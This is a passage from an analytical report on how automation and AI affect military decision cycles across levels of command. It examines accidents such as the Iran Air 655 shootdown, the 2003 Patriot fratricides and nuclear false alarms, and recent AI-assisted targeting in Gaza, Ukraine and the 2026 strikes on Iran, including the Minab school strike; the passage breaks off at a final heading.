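None of these games automates all three levels of war. Tarraf and colleagues used machines in a company-level engagement, and Payne used them at the level of government. In Drinkall's game, nations pick individual targets, but no theatre headquarters plans a campaign or receives reports that might be wrong.

A game that tested nested decision cycles would need a separate player at each level, each seeing only the reports and orders that reach it. It would also need a clock so that each level could act at its own pace. A tactical system might act every 20 seconds, while the theatre headquarters reviews the campaign once a day and the government meets when it can. The organisers could then plant one mistake, such as a crane reported as a launcher, and record which levels it reaches and whether anyone has time to stop it.

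Heath's warning explains part of the difficulty, since such a game would have to get both the combat and the politics right. Time is another obstacle. League and Dawson estimate that AI players can complete hundreds of runs in hours, whereas human players manage dozens over months. A practical compromise would be to have software play the lower levels many times, save the moments when an act reaches the government, and have human players decide only those, still under time pressure.

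## Accidents and false alarms in systems with several levels of command

Wargame organisers can plant a mistake and follow it from one level of command to the next. Accident investigators have to work back from the outcome through recordings, logs and memories, but they study real decisions. The account of each case below covers where the error arose, which levels received it, who had time to stop it, and what stopped it or failed to.

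### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. Seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry. Its report, the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), compares the data recorded by the ship's Aegis air-defence system with what the crew reported and remembered.

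| Iranian time | What happened | Distance from ship (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | The ship's radar detects the aircraft | 47 | Just after take-off |
| 10:20 | An operator announces an F-14 fighter, and the ship reports one to the task force | 34 | 6,200 ft |
| 10:21 | The captain says he will fire at 20 miles unless it turns away; the task force commander agrees but tells him to warn it first | 29 | 7,000 ft |
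| 10:22 | The captain holds his fire | 20 | 10,000 ft |
| 10:23 | The captain starts to hear that the aircraft is descending | 16 | 11,200 ft |
| 10:24 | The ship fires | 10 | 12,950 ft |

The error arose aboard the ship in two steps. The first involved identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a radio signal prompts an aircraft's transponder to reply with a code. An operator selected the Airbus as it left Bandar Abbas, but for almost 90 seconds his equipment stayed set to receive replies from the area of the airport. The Airbus sent a civilian code throughout. However, a military aircraft on the ground at the airport may have replied with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, and the weather that day could have carried its signal unusually far.

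The second step was a sailor's report that the aircraft was descending, although his own console must have shown it climbing. He was already convinced that he was watching an F-14. Navy medical specialists suggested that this was "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously make the facts fit what they expect. Fogarty thought it was also possible that the sailor had mixed up altitude and range.

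The crew was wrong about the aircraft even though the data from Aegis were correct. Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type, so it never showed that the label "F-14" was wrong. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude, which appeared only on a small read-out at each console. Fogarty concluded that Captain Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

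Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and he spent most of that time on the gunboats. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to bring the other to bear that books and equipment fell off the desks. He used command by negation and left the air picture to an experienced officer. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote that this officer passed on the reports of falling altitude without checking the console in front of him. Another officer jumped up and said that the aircraft might be an airliner, and Rogers raised his hand to show he had heard.

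Rear Admiral Anthony Less, the next level up, commanded the task force from a ship in Bahrain. He had about three minutes between the request and the launch, but no usable live data link, so he could not check the Vincennes's report. His operations office had a timetable of civilian flights, but it was not on the plot his staff were using. The flight was also 27 minutes late, so checking the timetable might not have identified it. His approval added an admiral's authority to the ship's report but no new information.

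Less added a safeguard by insisting on a warning. The Vincennes broadcast repeated warnings on a military and a civilian distress frequency. The pilot was climbing and talking to air traffic controllers, so he probably was not listening to either. Even if he was, he might not have realised the warnings were meant for him, because some addressed an "Iranian F-14" or an unidentified aircraft on a certain course. Rogers took the silence as another sign of hostility.

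The captain of the USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, correctly judged that the aircraft was no threat. He based this on its course, the F-14's capabilities against ships, the absence of radar signals and what he had seen on earlier occasions. Two of his crew remembered identifying it as a regular flight carrying pilgrims, but the officer they said they had told did not remember hearing this. The Vincennes had taken tactical command of the Sides a few minutes earlier, so a captain under Rogers's command had assessed the aircraft correctly, but the published report records no message passing that assessment to Rogers.

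Senior officers disagreed about how much the mistakes mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that altitude was decisive, given the other uncertainties and the short time left. He also thought the F-14 label made little difference, because without it the aircraft would still have counted as "unidentified assumed hostile". If Crowe was right, much of the explanation lies with higher levels of command. After an Iraqi aircraft hit the USS Stark in 1987, commanders had told captains that they need not wait for an enemy to shoot first. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around 4 July and of F-14s moving to Bandar Abbas. These warnings were reasonable, but they also gave the crew reason to expect an attack and F-14s in the area.

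The inquiry has an obvious weakness, since the US military was investigating itself. The investigators also had no access to the flight recorder or the wreckage.

The false report continued to spread after the missiles hit. Within about half an hour, the Vincennes reported that it had shot down an F-14, and the task force passed this on as confirmed. Nearly eight hours passed before the task force called it a "probable" F-14 and noted that an airliner was overdue. Even after that, the ship reported the aircraft's altitude as 7,800 feet and descending. Fogarty traced that figure to the aircraft's altitude 33 seconds after the missiles struck, when it was falling into the sea.

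The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Fogarty's findings with what Crowe first told the public. Crowe had described an aircraft diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal air corridor. The aircraft was climbing at between 400 and 475 miles an hour, inside the corridor. The Pentagon had hours rather than the minutes available to the ship, but it was relying on the ship's own account. The error therefore affected nearly the whole chain of command, although it reached the government only after the tactical decision.

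### A battery with few outside contacts

Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reconstructs what happened.

A Patriot battery was watching for ballistic missiles when a Tornado jet began its descent. The battery's computer classified the aircraft as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and received no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and their rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

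The first error was that the software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to include a descending jet. Programmers had based them on missiles from all over the world rather than on the known threat from Iraq. Several other weaknesses contributed. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, that gave the aircrew no warning. The battery could not use a second, unencrypted IFF mode, which all coalition aircraft used, because it had not loaded the codes.

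The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Its crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace, which would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft. The missing equipment may also explain why they did not have the codes.

The crew reacted quickly, engaged early and trusted the system, as the army had taught them. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would have been a better check in that minute than anything the crew could look up, but if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have killed them.

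Hawley (2017), an army engineering psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, uses Boyd's loop in *Patriot Wars* to describe how crew and machine divide the work. The radar detects and classifies an object, and people then orient themselves by adding outside information and context, but this battery had very little outside information.

### An order that meant two things

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left Patriot in automatic mode but had units put their launchers on standby, so the system could track a target but not fire.

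| Mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Launches only if an operator approves |
| Automatic | No launch | Launches unless an operator stops it |

The second accident happened under this arrangement. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion level ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker looked for a target near the predicted point. There was no ballistic missile there, but the seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and its pilot was killed.

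In this case the higher echelon turned a false track into a launch. A pause such as standby can give people more time to intervene, but here the command that ended the pause also released the weapon. The director believed he still had a decision to make. In the terms used for supervised machines, he thought there was a human in the loop, but the batteries' settings left a human only on the loop.

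An army board recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the engagement after launch, when the board thought there was enough evidence to do so. Hawley considers this hindsight and doubts that the launch crew knew they had fired on an aircraft. The two views are partly compatible, since the evidence may have been on a screen that nobody had time to interpret.

### Why so many of the launches were mistakes

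The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, considered Patriot's missile defence in 2003 a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were protecting, and none of those missiles caused any damage. But according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, 18 per cent of all Patriot engagements, or two in 11, were against friendly aircraft.

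Both assessments can be right because so many friendly aircraft were flying. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot fired on roughly one in 20,000. If Patriot had faced 900 enemy missiles instead of nine, the same two mistakes would have made up 0.2 per cent of engagements. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for this war.

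Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to intercept incoming nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few airliners or friendly jets fly there, and an army expecting nuclear war will accept more risk. When Patriot entered service in 1984, crews had instructions not to use automatic mode. The army changed its approach after using that mode against Iraqi missiles in 1991.

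Training had also shifted towards missiles. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an army briefing which found that 12 years of this focus had eroded some of the skills needed to track other aircraft. Hawley adds that the army was using less experienced crews, training them less, and teaching them drills by rote. He had warned of these problems in an unpublished paper in 1992. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if the crew has the authority to stop it. Laboratory findings on monitoring are consistent with this view.

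Some of the faults predated the war. The Defense Science Board noted that the encrypted IFF mode had performed poorly in many training exercises, yet the problem had never received enough support for a lasting repair. Headquarters had years to deal with this weakness before the crew that fired on the Tornado had to do so in a minute.

After the second accident, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, required specific approval for every launch. No Patriot fired again during the invasion. The higher level of command had stopped the accidents, but Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such approval, and that Iraq happened to fire no more of them. The think tank CNAS (2026) considers this loss of trust in the Patriot more damaging than the accidents. That judgement may be too strong, since three airmen died, but if Iraq had fired another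 missile, it might well have got through.

### Two false warnings of nuclear attack

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air-defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack. The same attack appeared at Strategic Air Command, which controlled US bombers and land-based missiles, and at the Pentagon and its alternate command post. The US General Accounting Office later explained in its review of the warning system that data from a test scenario had entered the computers that handled live warnings.

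Several levels of command received the false data almost at once. Senior officers held an emergency conference, missile crews went on higher alert, and fighters took off. The aircraft from which a president could command a nuclear war also took off, without the president aboard. Four command posts agreed with one another only because they were all receiving the same false data.

Officers stopped the alarm by bypassing the computer and contacting the sites that operated the warning satellites and radars. The test data had not reached those sites, and none had detected a missile. The alarm lasted about six minutes. NORAD later set up a separate facility for tests, which dealt with the source of this particular error.

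The Soviet alarm came shortly after midnight in Moscow on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for the early-warning satellites when the system reported one missile launched from the United States, followed by four more. Petrov had a few minutes to assess the warning and told his superiors it was false. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

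Petrov told the Washington Post in 1999 that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new, and operators checking its images could not see a launch. Soviet ground radars had detected nothing, but this was weak evidence in the first minutes because American missiles would still have been below the radars' horizon. So Petrov had less independent evidence than the officers at NORAD and relied more on what he knew about strategy. That reasoning would have misled him if an attack had begun with a few missiles meant to disable Soviet command posts.

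Petrov's decision kept a tactical-level sensor error from reaching the government as a confirmed attack. A different report from him would not necessarily have started a war. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that neither country would have launched on the basis of a single source. The record is also much thinner than for the Vincennes, because most of the details come from what Petrov recalled years later.

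### Missile flight time and the leader's decision

In both alarms, officers had to finish checking before a leader ran out of time to respond. For a government that wants to launch its own land-based missiles before incoming ones destroy them, the time left for the leader to decide is

flight time − detection and assessment − reaching and briefing the leader − sending the order and launching

The flight times below are typical, but the other figures are rounded assumptions.

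| | Missile from another continent | Missile from a submarine near the coast |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 min | 12 min |
| Detection and assessment | 4 min | 4 min |
| Reaching and briefing the leader | 5 min | 5 min |
| Sending the order and launching | 8 min | 8 min |
| Left for the decision | 13 min | None (5 min too late) |

If officers need another six minutes to check a doubtful warning, the leader in the first column still has seven minutes. In the second column, the response would come too late even if the leader decided instantly. Better software could shorten the assessment and perhaps the briefing, but even if both took no time, the leader in the second column would have only four minutes.

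The intervention window for a nuclear false alarm depends on which weapons a government is willing to lose, as well as on how fast its officers work. A government with missile submarines hidden at sea can wait until warheads have landed and still retaliate. It would risk losing its land-based missiles, and perhaps its leaders, but would not have to act on a warning that might be false.

Delay posed less danger at NORAD than it seemed to pose aboard the Vincennes. Rogers believed he had to fire before the aircraft came close enough to attack, so every minute of checking seemed to increase the danger to his ship. The officers at NORAD could check for six minutes and still have time to respond to missiles from the Soviet Union. If the screens had shown missiles from submarines close to the coast, six minutes might have seemed too long.

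### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets provide a rare detailed record of automated systems reacting to one another. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. That September, staff at two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint reconstruction of the crash.

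| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14:32 | A large investor starts a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 14:41 | High-speed traders that had bought some of the contracts begin to sell them, and the price falls faster |
| 14:45:13–14:45:27 | High-speed traders buy and sell more than 27,000 contracts, but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 14:45:28 | The futures exchange automatically pauses trading for five seconds |
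| By about 15:00 | Most shares are again trading near their earlier values |

The contracts tracked an index of large US companies. The investor's program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. As high-speed traders passed the same contracts back and forth, volume rose, so the program sold faster. A person watching the volume might have wrongly thought there were plenty of buyers.

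The futures price fell by more than 5 per cent in the four and a half minutes before the pause. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the corresponding shares, which spread the fall from the Chicago futures market to the stock exchanges. This resembles a failure spreading sideways between units that share data. Supervisors could not have worked out in four and a half minutes what was happening, as the regulators' staffs needed almost five months to do so.

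The exchange's computer triggered the pause when it detected that further trades could cause an excessive price move. During the five seconds, selling pressure eased somewhat and more buyers appeared. The futures price stabilised when trading resumed, and then rose. The pause worked without anyone having to understand the cause, though the rule had to be designed beforehand.

Many individual shares kept falling after the futures began to recover, because the pause in futures trading did not apply to them and many automated traders had withdrawn. Some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. In war, pausing one system would likewise leave other systems acting on what they had already received.

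The timing does not prove that the pause caused the recovery, since buyers might have returned anyway at such low prices. The regulators' account of the cause is also open to dispute. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, over deceptive orders that they said had contributed to the crash. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders.

The analogy with armed forces has limits that matter for proposals for automatic pauses in war. One exchange could halt all trading in a contract at the same instant, whereas each of two hostile armies would fear that the other was still moving. The exchanges cancelled the trades at the most extreme prices that evening, but a missile strike cannot be undone. Most traders also wanted order restored, but an attacker may not. The crash still shows that a loop between machines can run through several connected systems before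 their supervisors understand it, and that a delay of a few seconds may help if it applies to everyone in the loop.

### Time and separate evidence

The military cases do not divide neatly into fast accidents and slow rescues.

| Person or group deciding | Time | Evidence against the alarm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain of the Vincennes | Under 4 minutes | Altitude and civilian code on the consoles, and the Sides's assessment | Fired |
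| Patriot crew and the Tornado | About 1 minute | The wider air picture, which the crew did not have | Fired |
| NORAD officers | About 6 minutes | Direct reports from satellite and radar sites | Cancelled the alarm |
| Petrov | A few minutes | The small number of missiles and doubts about the satellites | Reported a false alarm |

Rogers had nearly four minutes and good evidence within reach, while Petrov had perhaps no more time and rather poorer evidence. Looking for evidence that did not depend on the original report seems to have mattered more than time or the quality of the evidence at hand. NORAD's procedure included this step. Aboard the Vincennes, the officer who could have checked the altitude trusted colleagues who had been reliable before.

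The comparison is uneven, though, because Rogers was in a gun battle, and the Patriot crew was at war and believed a missile was flying at it. An unidentified aircraft was therefore more likely to be an enemy than a nuclear attack was to be under way on an ordinary morning in 1979. People also find it easier to doubt an alarm when the response would start a nuclear war than when they think their own ship is about to be hit. With so few cases, nobody can separate these influences from the effect of independent evidence.

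Slower or more senior levels of command did not always catch errors. NORAD's officers recognized that the attack warning was false, and the Air Force stopped further Patriot launches. But Less approved the Vincennes's mistaken plan, Crowe repeated the ship's mistaken report, and the Patriot battalion gave the order that released a missile at a false track. More time alone would not have been enough for Less, because without a data link he could only have asked the Vincennes to repeat what it had already reported.

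Replacing the people with software would have affected each case differently. Software that compared the reported altitude with the recorded one might have helped Rogers. More automation would not have helped the Tornado, because the first error came from the machine and its operators accepted it. The F/A-18 was lost because an order had a different effect in the software than people expected, a kind of error that can occur even when both the people and the software work as intended.

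These cases are famous because of how they ended, so they cannot show how often such errors occur. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's air traffic control centre in one week of July 1988, and inquiries rarely examine flights on which nothing goes wrong. The nuclear alarms have the opposite bias, because no known alarm led to a nuclear war. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, two alarms that ended without disaster would be consistent with a chance of disaster anywhere from zero to 78 per cent per alarm.

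Near misses would be more informative, but few are recorded. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports that Patriot nearly fired on friendly aircraft in 1991, though the army came away from that war confident in the system. He also reports that incidents like those of 2003 recurred in army tests of later software versions, particularly when a test departed from its script.

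## Decision times in military trials and in recent wars

Armed forces can easily time new command software, but to count its mistakes they have to find out afterwards what was actually on the ground. The figures they publish are therefore mostly about speed, and many come from the service that ran the trial or the company that sells the software. Much of what is known about errors in war comes from anonymous officials.

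### Project Convergence

In 2020 the US Army connected satellites, drones, guns and software in the Arizona desert for the first Project Convergence, a series of experiments in passing target data quickly from sensors to weapons. A program called FIRESTORM recommended which weapon should fire at each target. Army leaders said the time from sensor to shooter had fallen from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. This is the same change as in the invented example of officers who review every strike.

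The 20 seconds is the time a target report takes to get from the sensor to the unit that fires. It excludes the shell's flight and the time needed to find out what it hit. The figure also does not measure how often the software identified a target correctly. That is hard to judge on a proving ground closed to the public, where there are few lorries with cranes that the software could mistake for targets.

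An Air Force test shows how much accuracy can depend on such conditions. Defense One reported in December 2021 that Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson had described an experimental program trained to find a missile in images taken at a slant. When the images were taken from almost directly overhead, the program was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence was about 90 per cent. A faster network would get such identifications to the gun crews sooner but would not make the identifications more accurate.

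Project Convergence shortened a tactical cycle, but the Army's claim does not include the time a higher headquarters needs to decide which targets are worth hitting, or to revise that decision after the first few hits.

### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force tested planning software in 2025 in a series of wargames called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026), an article on a trade website, relays the results. One task was to choose which available weapons to use against a target. This takes time because a battle manager may need to find weapons on two different aircraft, a third aircraft to supply intelligence, and a data link between them.

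Col. John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, said that two companies' systems produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. He said the machines made recommendations 16 times as fast as people and produced 30 times as many, which suggests that the people produced perhaps ten per problem.

A commander needs only one of the 300 solutions, and reading them all at ten seconds each would take 50 minutes, so in practice the commander will look at only the first few. The systems ranked the solutions by the situation and the commander's intent, so the ranking rules out most of them before a human decides. If the ranking doesn't match that intent, the best plan may be too far down the list for the commander to see.

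In another of the 2025 tests, military personnel from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom competed with the software on hypothetical problems.

| | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to produce courses of action | 19 min | 90 per cent less, or about 2 min |
| Plans that were viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% |

These are the Air Force's own figures, and the software's time is based on reading "90 percent faster" as a tenth of the time. If the figures are correct, the software was quicker and better, which would weaken the usual objection that faster planning is less accurate. But the trained staff's plans failed half the time, which is a low standard of comparison. The staff may have been working on unfamiliar problems, or the judges may have applied rules that were also built into the software. Collins doesn't give the number of plans or explain how they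 were judged.

Ohlund also said that nobody observed any hallucinations, which are false outputs that a language model presents as fact. The strength of this evidence depends on how many outputs people checked. If they checked 6,000 and found none, the true rate could be as high as 0.05 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. If they checked 60, it could be 5 per cent. The absence of hallucinations also does not rule out ordinary mistakes, and 3 per cent of the software's plans in the second test were not viable. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, a Space Force officer who worked on the same programme, told a conference in September 2025 that the machine's plans in one experiment had come much faster but were not all viable.

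The Air Force timed only the drafting of plans, not the commander's choice, the orders or the flight. If those steps took 40 minutes, cutting the drafting from 19 minutes to two would shorten the whole cycle from 59 minutes to 42, or by 29 per cent. As with Project Convergence, only the tactical level became faster.

### Agent Network

Both series of trials are part of the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors of all the services. Military Times reports that the Pentagon is devoting billions of dollars to the plan. In January 2026 the department added to it, promising in its AI strategy to develop AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (quoted in Davidovic, 2026, *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*). The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

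In June 2026 the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, launched Agent Network. According to Richard and colleagues, its agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. The department promised rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight during development and fielding. The announcement describes plans and contains no trial results to compare with those of DASH.

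If Agent Network works as the strategy describes, it could speed up the operational level as well as the tactical one. A theatre headquarters that now ranks its targets at a daily meeting would receive new options at any hour. Its staff could then change orders before seeing the results of the previous ones, unless someone decided how often the headquarters should act on the options.

Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, thinks the greater danger comes earlier, when agents combine data from many sensors. In one of her examples, a radar measures a vehicle's speed at 45 miles an hour and a camera measures 38. An agent might attribute the difference to the sensors' delays and angles and merge the two readings into one vehicle. That is often right, but if there were two vehicles, the commander sees only one, with no sign that the agent made a choice.

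She traces the problem to the features that make such agents useful. An agent can send another sensor to look without asking, interpret a vague report, break an order into smaller aims and reorder them, and record which sources proved reliable. People once used their own judgement for each of these tasks. In her view, a human who approves the result can no longer exercise the judgement that international proposals on military AI require.

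Her conclusion may not hold in every case. A commander can ask to see the two original readings, and a careful design could show them without being asked. Checking them takes time, however, and a commander has to suspect a problem before asking. Davidovic says it is unclear how far armies have adopted such agents. For example, she found no public evidence that a language model underlies Lattice, a command system that its maker, Anduril, advertises as working at speeds "beyond human capacity".

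### Target lists in Gaza

Israel has used software to propose targets in Gaza on a scale that no trial has matched. One system, the Gospel, recommends buildings, and another, Lavender, recommends people. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli armed forces until January 2023, said in an interview that year that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but produced 100 a day with the new system during the war of 2021. He said it attacked half of them. In the war that began in October 2023, the army reported hitting 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or nearly 430 a day.

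These output figures are official or near-official, but the reported time per target comes from a leak. In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six anonymous intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that they often spent about 20 seconds on a person before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. They also said the army knew from a sample that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

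The army denied this. It said that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Both accounts include a database and a human check before a strike, but they differ on what the software contributes and how thorough the check is. Outsiders cannot settle this without the army's records.

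If the officers are right, the approval was a very narrow check. Confirming that the target is a man can reveal that a suspect's wife is carrying his phone, but not that the software has picked the wrong man. Reviewing all 37,000 names would have taken about 206 officer-hours at 20 seconds each, or nearly 3,100 at five minutes each. An error rate of 10 per cent would mean 3,700 people were wrongly listed, although being listed did not necessarily mean being attacked.

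The officers also said that commanders had decided beforehand how many civilian deaths to allow in a strike, up to 15 or 20 for a low-ranking militant. The army disputes this too. If the officers are right, the higher level of command kept up with the faster listing of targets by ruling on thousands of cases at once, so senior officers had no occasion to notice that a particular strike was a mistake.

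### Artillery and drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, software has shortened cycles mainly at the bottom of the chain of command. GIS Arta, which Ukrainian programmers developed, takes a target report from a drone, a radar or an observer and offers the target to a gun, mortar or launcher within range. The guns can stand far apart, which makes them harder to destroy. The Times of London reported in 2022 that the system cut the time to fire from about 20 minutes to one. That report is a wartime account of a successful national product and does not cover errors.

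Some Ukrainian drones now steer themselves for the last part of the flight. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and the drone keeps flying towards it even if jamming cuts the radio link. In a 2025 report for the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar wrote that such guidance raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. This is a hit rate, so a drone that follows the wrong lorry to the end counts as a success.

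At 100 km/h, a drone covers its last 500 metres in 18 seconds. If the link fails at that point, the human is out of the loop and cannot call off the attack. Without the new guidance, the jammed drone would probably miss, so automation has made the attack more likely to succeed when a human can no longer prevent a mistake.

There is less evidence that higher levels of command became faster. Military Times describes small-unit leaders who had to make serious decisions with little guidance because Russian jamming had disrupted their communications. A battalion that cannot reach its platoons does not benefit from their shorter cycles until the link returns, and it may then learn of many decisions at once. Jon Macaskill, a retired commander of US Navy special forces, told Military Times that people's understanding of a situation can diverge from the real one within minutes.

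### Operation Epic Fury

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, in a campaign the US military calls Operation Epic Fury. Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed in a video message in March that his forces used several AI tools. According to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026), he said the tools helped them sift large amounts of data in seconds.

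The main system was Maven, made by the company Palantir. It combines more than 150 sources of data and lets users plan and coordinate operations, including strikes. Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, cites unnamed sources who said that AI tools such as Anthropic's language model Claude had flagged possible targets for commanders. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told a Senate committee that humans make the decisions and that AI makes no lethal decisions. The two statements are compatible, because software can propose every target while a human approves each one.

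In a video that Palantir posted in March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems, and that Maven lets them do it all in one. This is an official's praise in a company's publicity, but it describes a specific change. Each transfer took time, and it also meant that another person saw the target. Nobody seems to have recorded how many mistakes those people caught, so it is hard to know what was lost by removing the transfers.

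*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, gives the most detailed account of the targeting in the US attack on Iran. In earlier conflicts, staff needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and compare them with the aims of the operation. Before the attack, Maven cut much of this work to several minutes, according to people involved in an internal Pentagon inquiry. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Pentagon counted 13,000 in the first weeks, according to an Atlantic article relayed by the Russian site 72news.ru in *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026).

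A thousand strikes in a day averages one every 86 seconds. The reviewers did not have to work at that pace, because planners had drawn up the first day's list beforehand. How long anyone spent on each target is unknown.

### The school in Minab

On that first day, two US Tomahawk missiles struck a primary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people. At least 123 of them were children. Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children were killed, and some later reports put the total death toll above 170.

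The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. By about 2017, it had separate entrances and walls dividing it from the base, and a commercial satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and markings for games. Unnamed officials told Bloomberg that the military's targeting database still listed the site as a Guard facility. An intelligence analyst had noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to that database.

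The reports are not entirely consistent. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* repeats a New York Times finding that officials had relied on satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. Images of that age would date from about 2019, when the playground was already visible in commercial satellite images. Perhaps the officials' images were older or coarser than the commercial ones, or nobody checked them for signs of a school.

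The entry then went into Maven with other possible targets and came out among those recommended for the first day. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders traditionally review targets before or after such a recommendation. If they all worked from the same entry, their approvals added little, since each could confirm only that the target matched the database. Separate evidence existed in the analyst's note and in images that anyone could buy.

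The Pentagon's teams for reducing harm to civilians might have looked for the error, but Hegseth had cut them by roughly 90 per cent, and Centcom's team had gone from ten people to one. No member of that team reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and planners chose not to involve the team. It is unclear whether a review would have caught the error.

Checking each target against a recent image would at least have been feasible. If each comparison took five minutes, 1,000 targets would take 83 hours, about one day for a team of ten or more than ten working days for one person. The real check may take longer, and the images have to be available, but the example suggests that the shortage of people did as much as the speed of the software to prevent such checks.

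### What investigators have established about the strike

The evidence comes from investigators with different powers and different access, and the Pentagon has not published its own report.

| Claim | Who makes it | What stands against it or is missing |
|---|---|---|
| US forces struck the school | A UN fact-finding mission, and unnamed officials in the Pentagon inquiry | The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility |
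| The database listed the school as a military site | Unnamed officials | The Pentagon has released no documents |
| Some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven | Unnamed officials | Palantir finds no evidence that its software was at fault |
| US forces used Maven and Claude that day to identify and rank targets | Iran's envoy at the UN, citing press reports | The Pentagon confirms AI tools, but says humans decided |

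The UN mission reported on 17 September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces were responsible for the attack and that it was a war crime, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission called the school a clearly identifiable civilian building and found no evidence of military use. It concluded that the failure to check went beyond negligence, because the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply.

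The mission also said that US forces had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, which differs from the account of an old database entry that nobody had corrected. Both could be true, since a report about a commander would seem more believable if the database listed the building as a Guard facility. The distinction matters for speed because analysts can correct a database entry at any time over several years but have to check a tip about a commander before he leaves.

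President Trump at first blamed Iran. In June he said that nobody had attacked the school on purpose, and in July that people might never be able to say what happened. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the military had delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike. The Atlantic wrote on 22 November that the Pentagon had still not named the causes.

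### What part AI played

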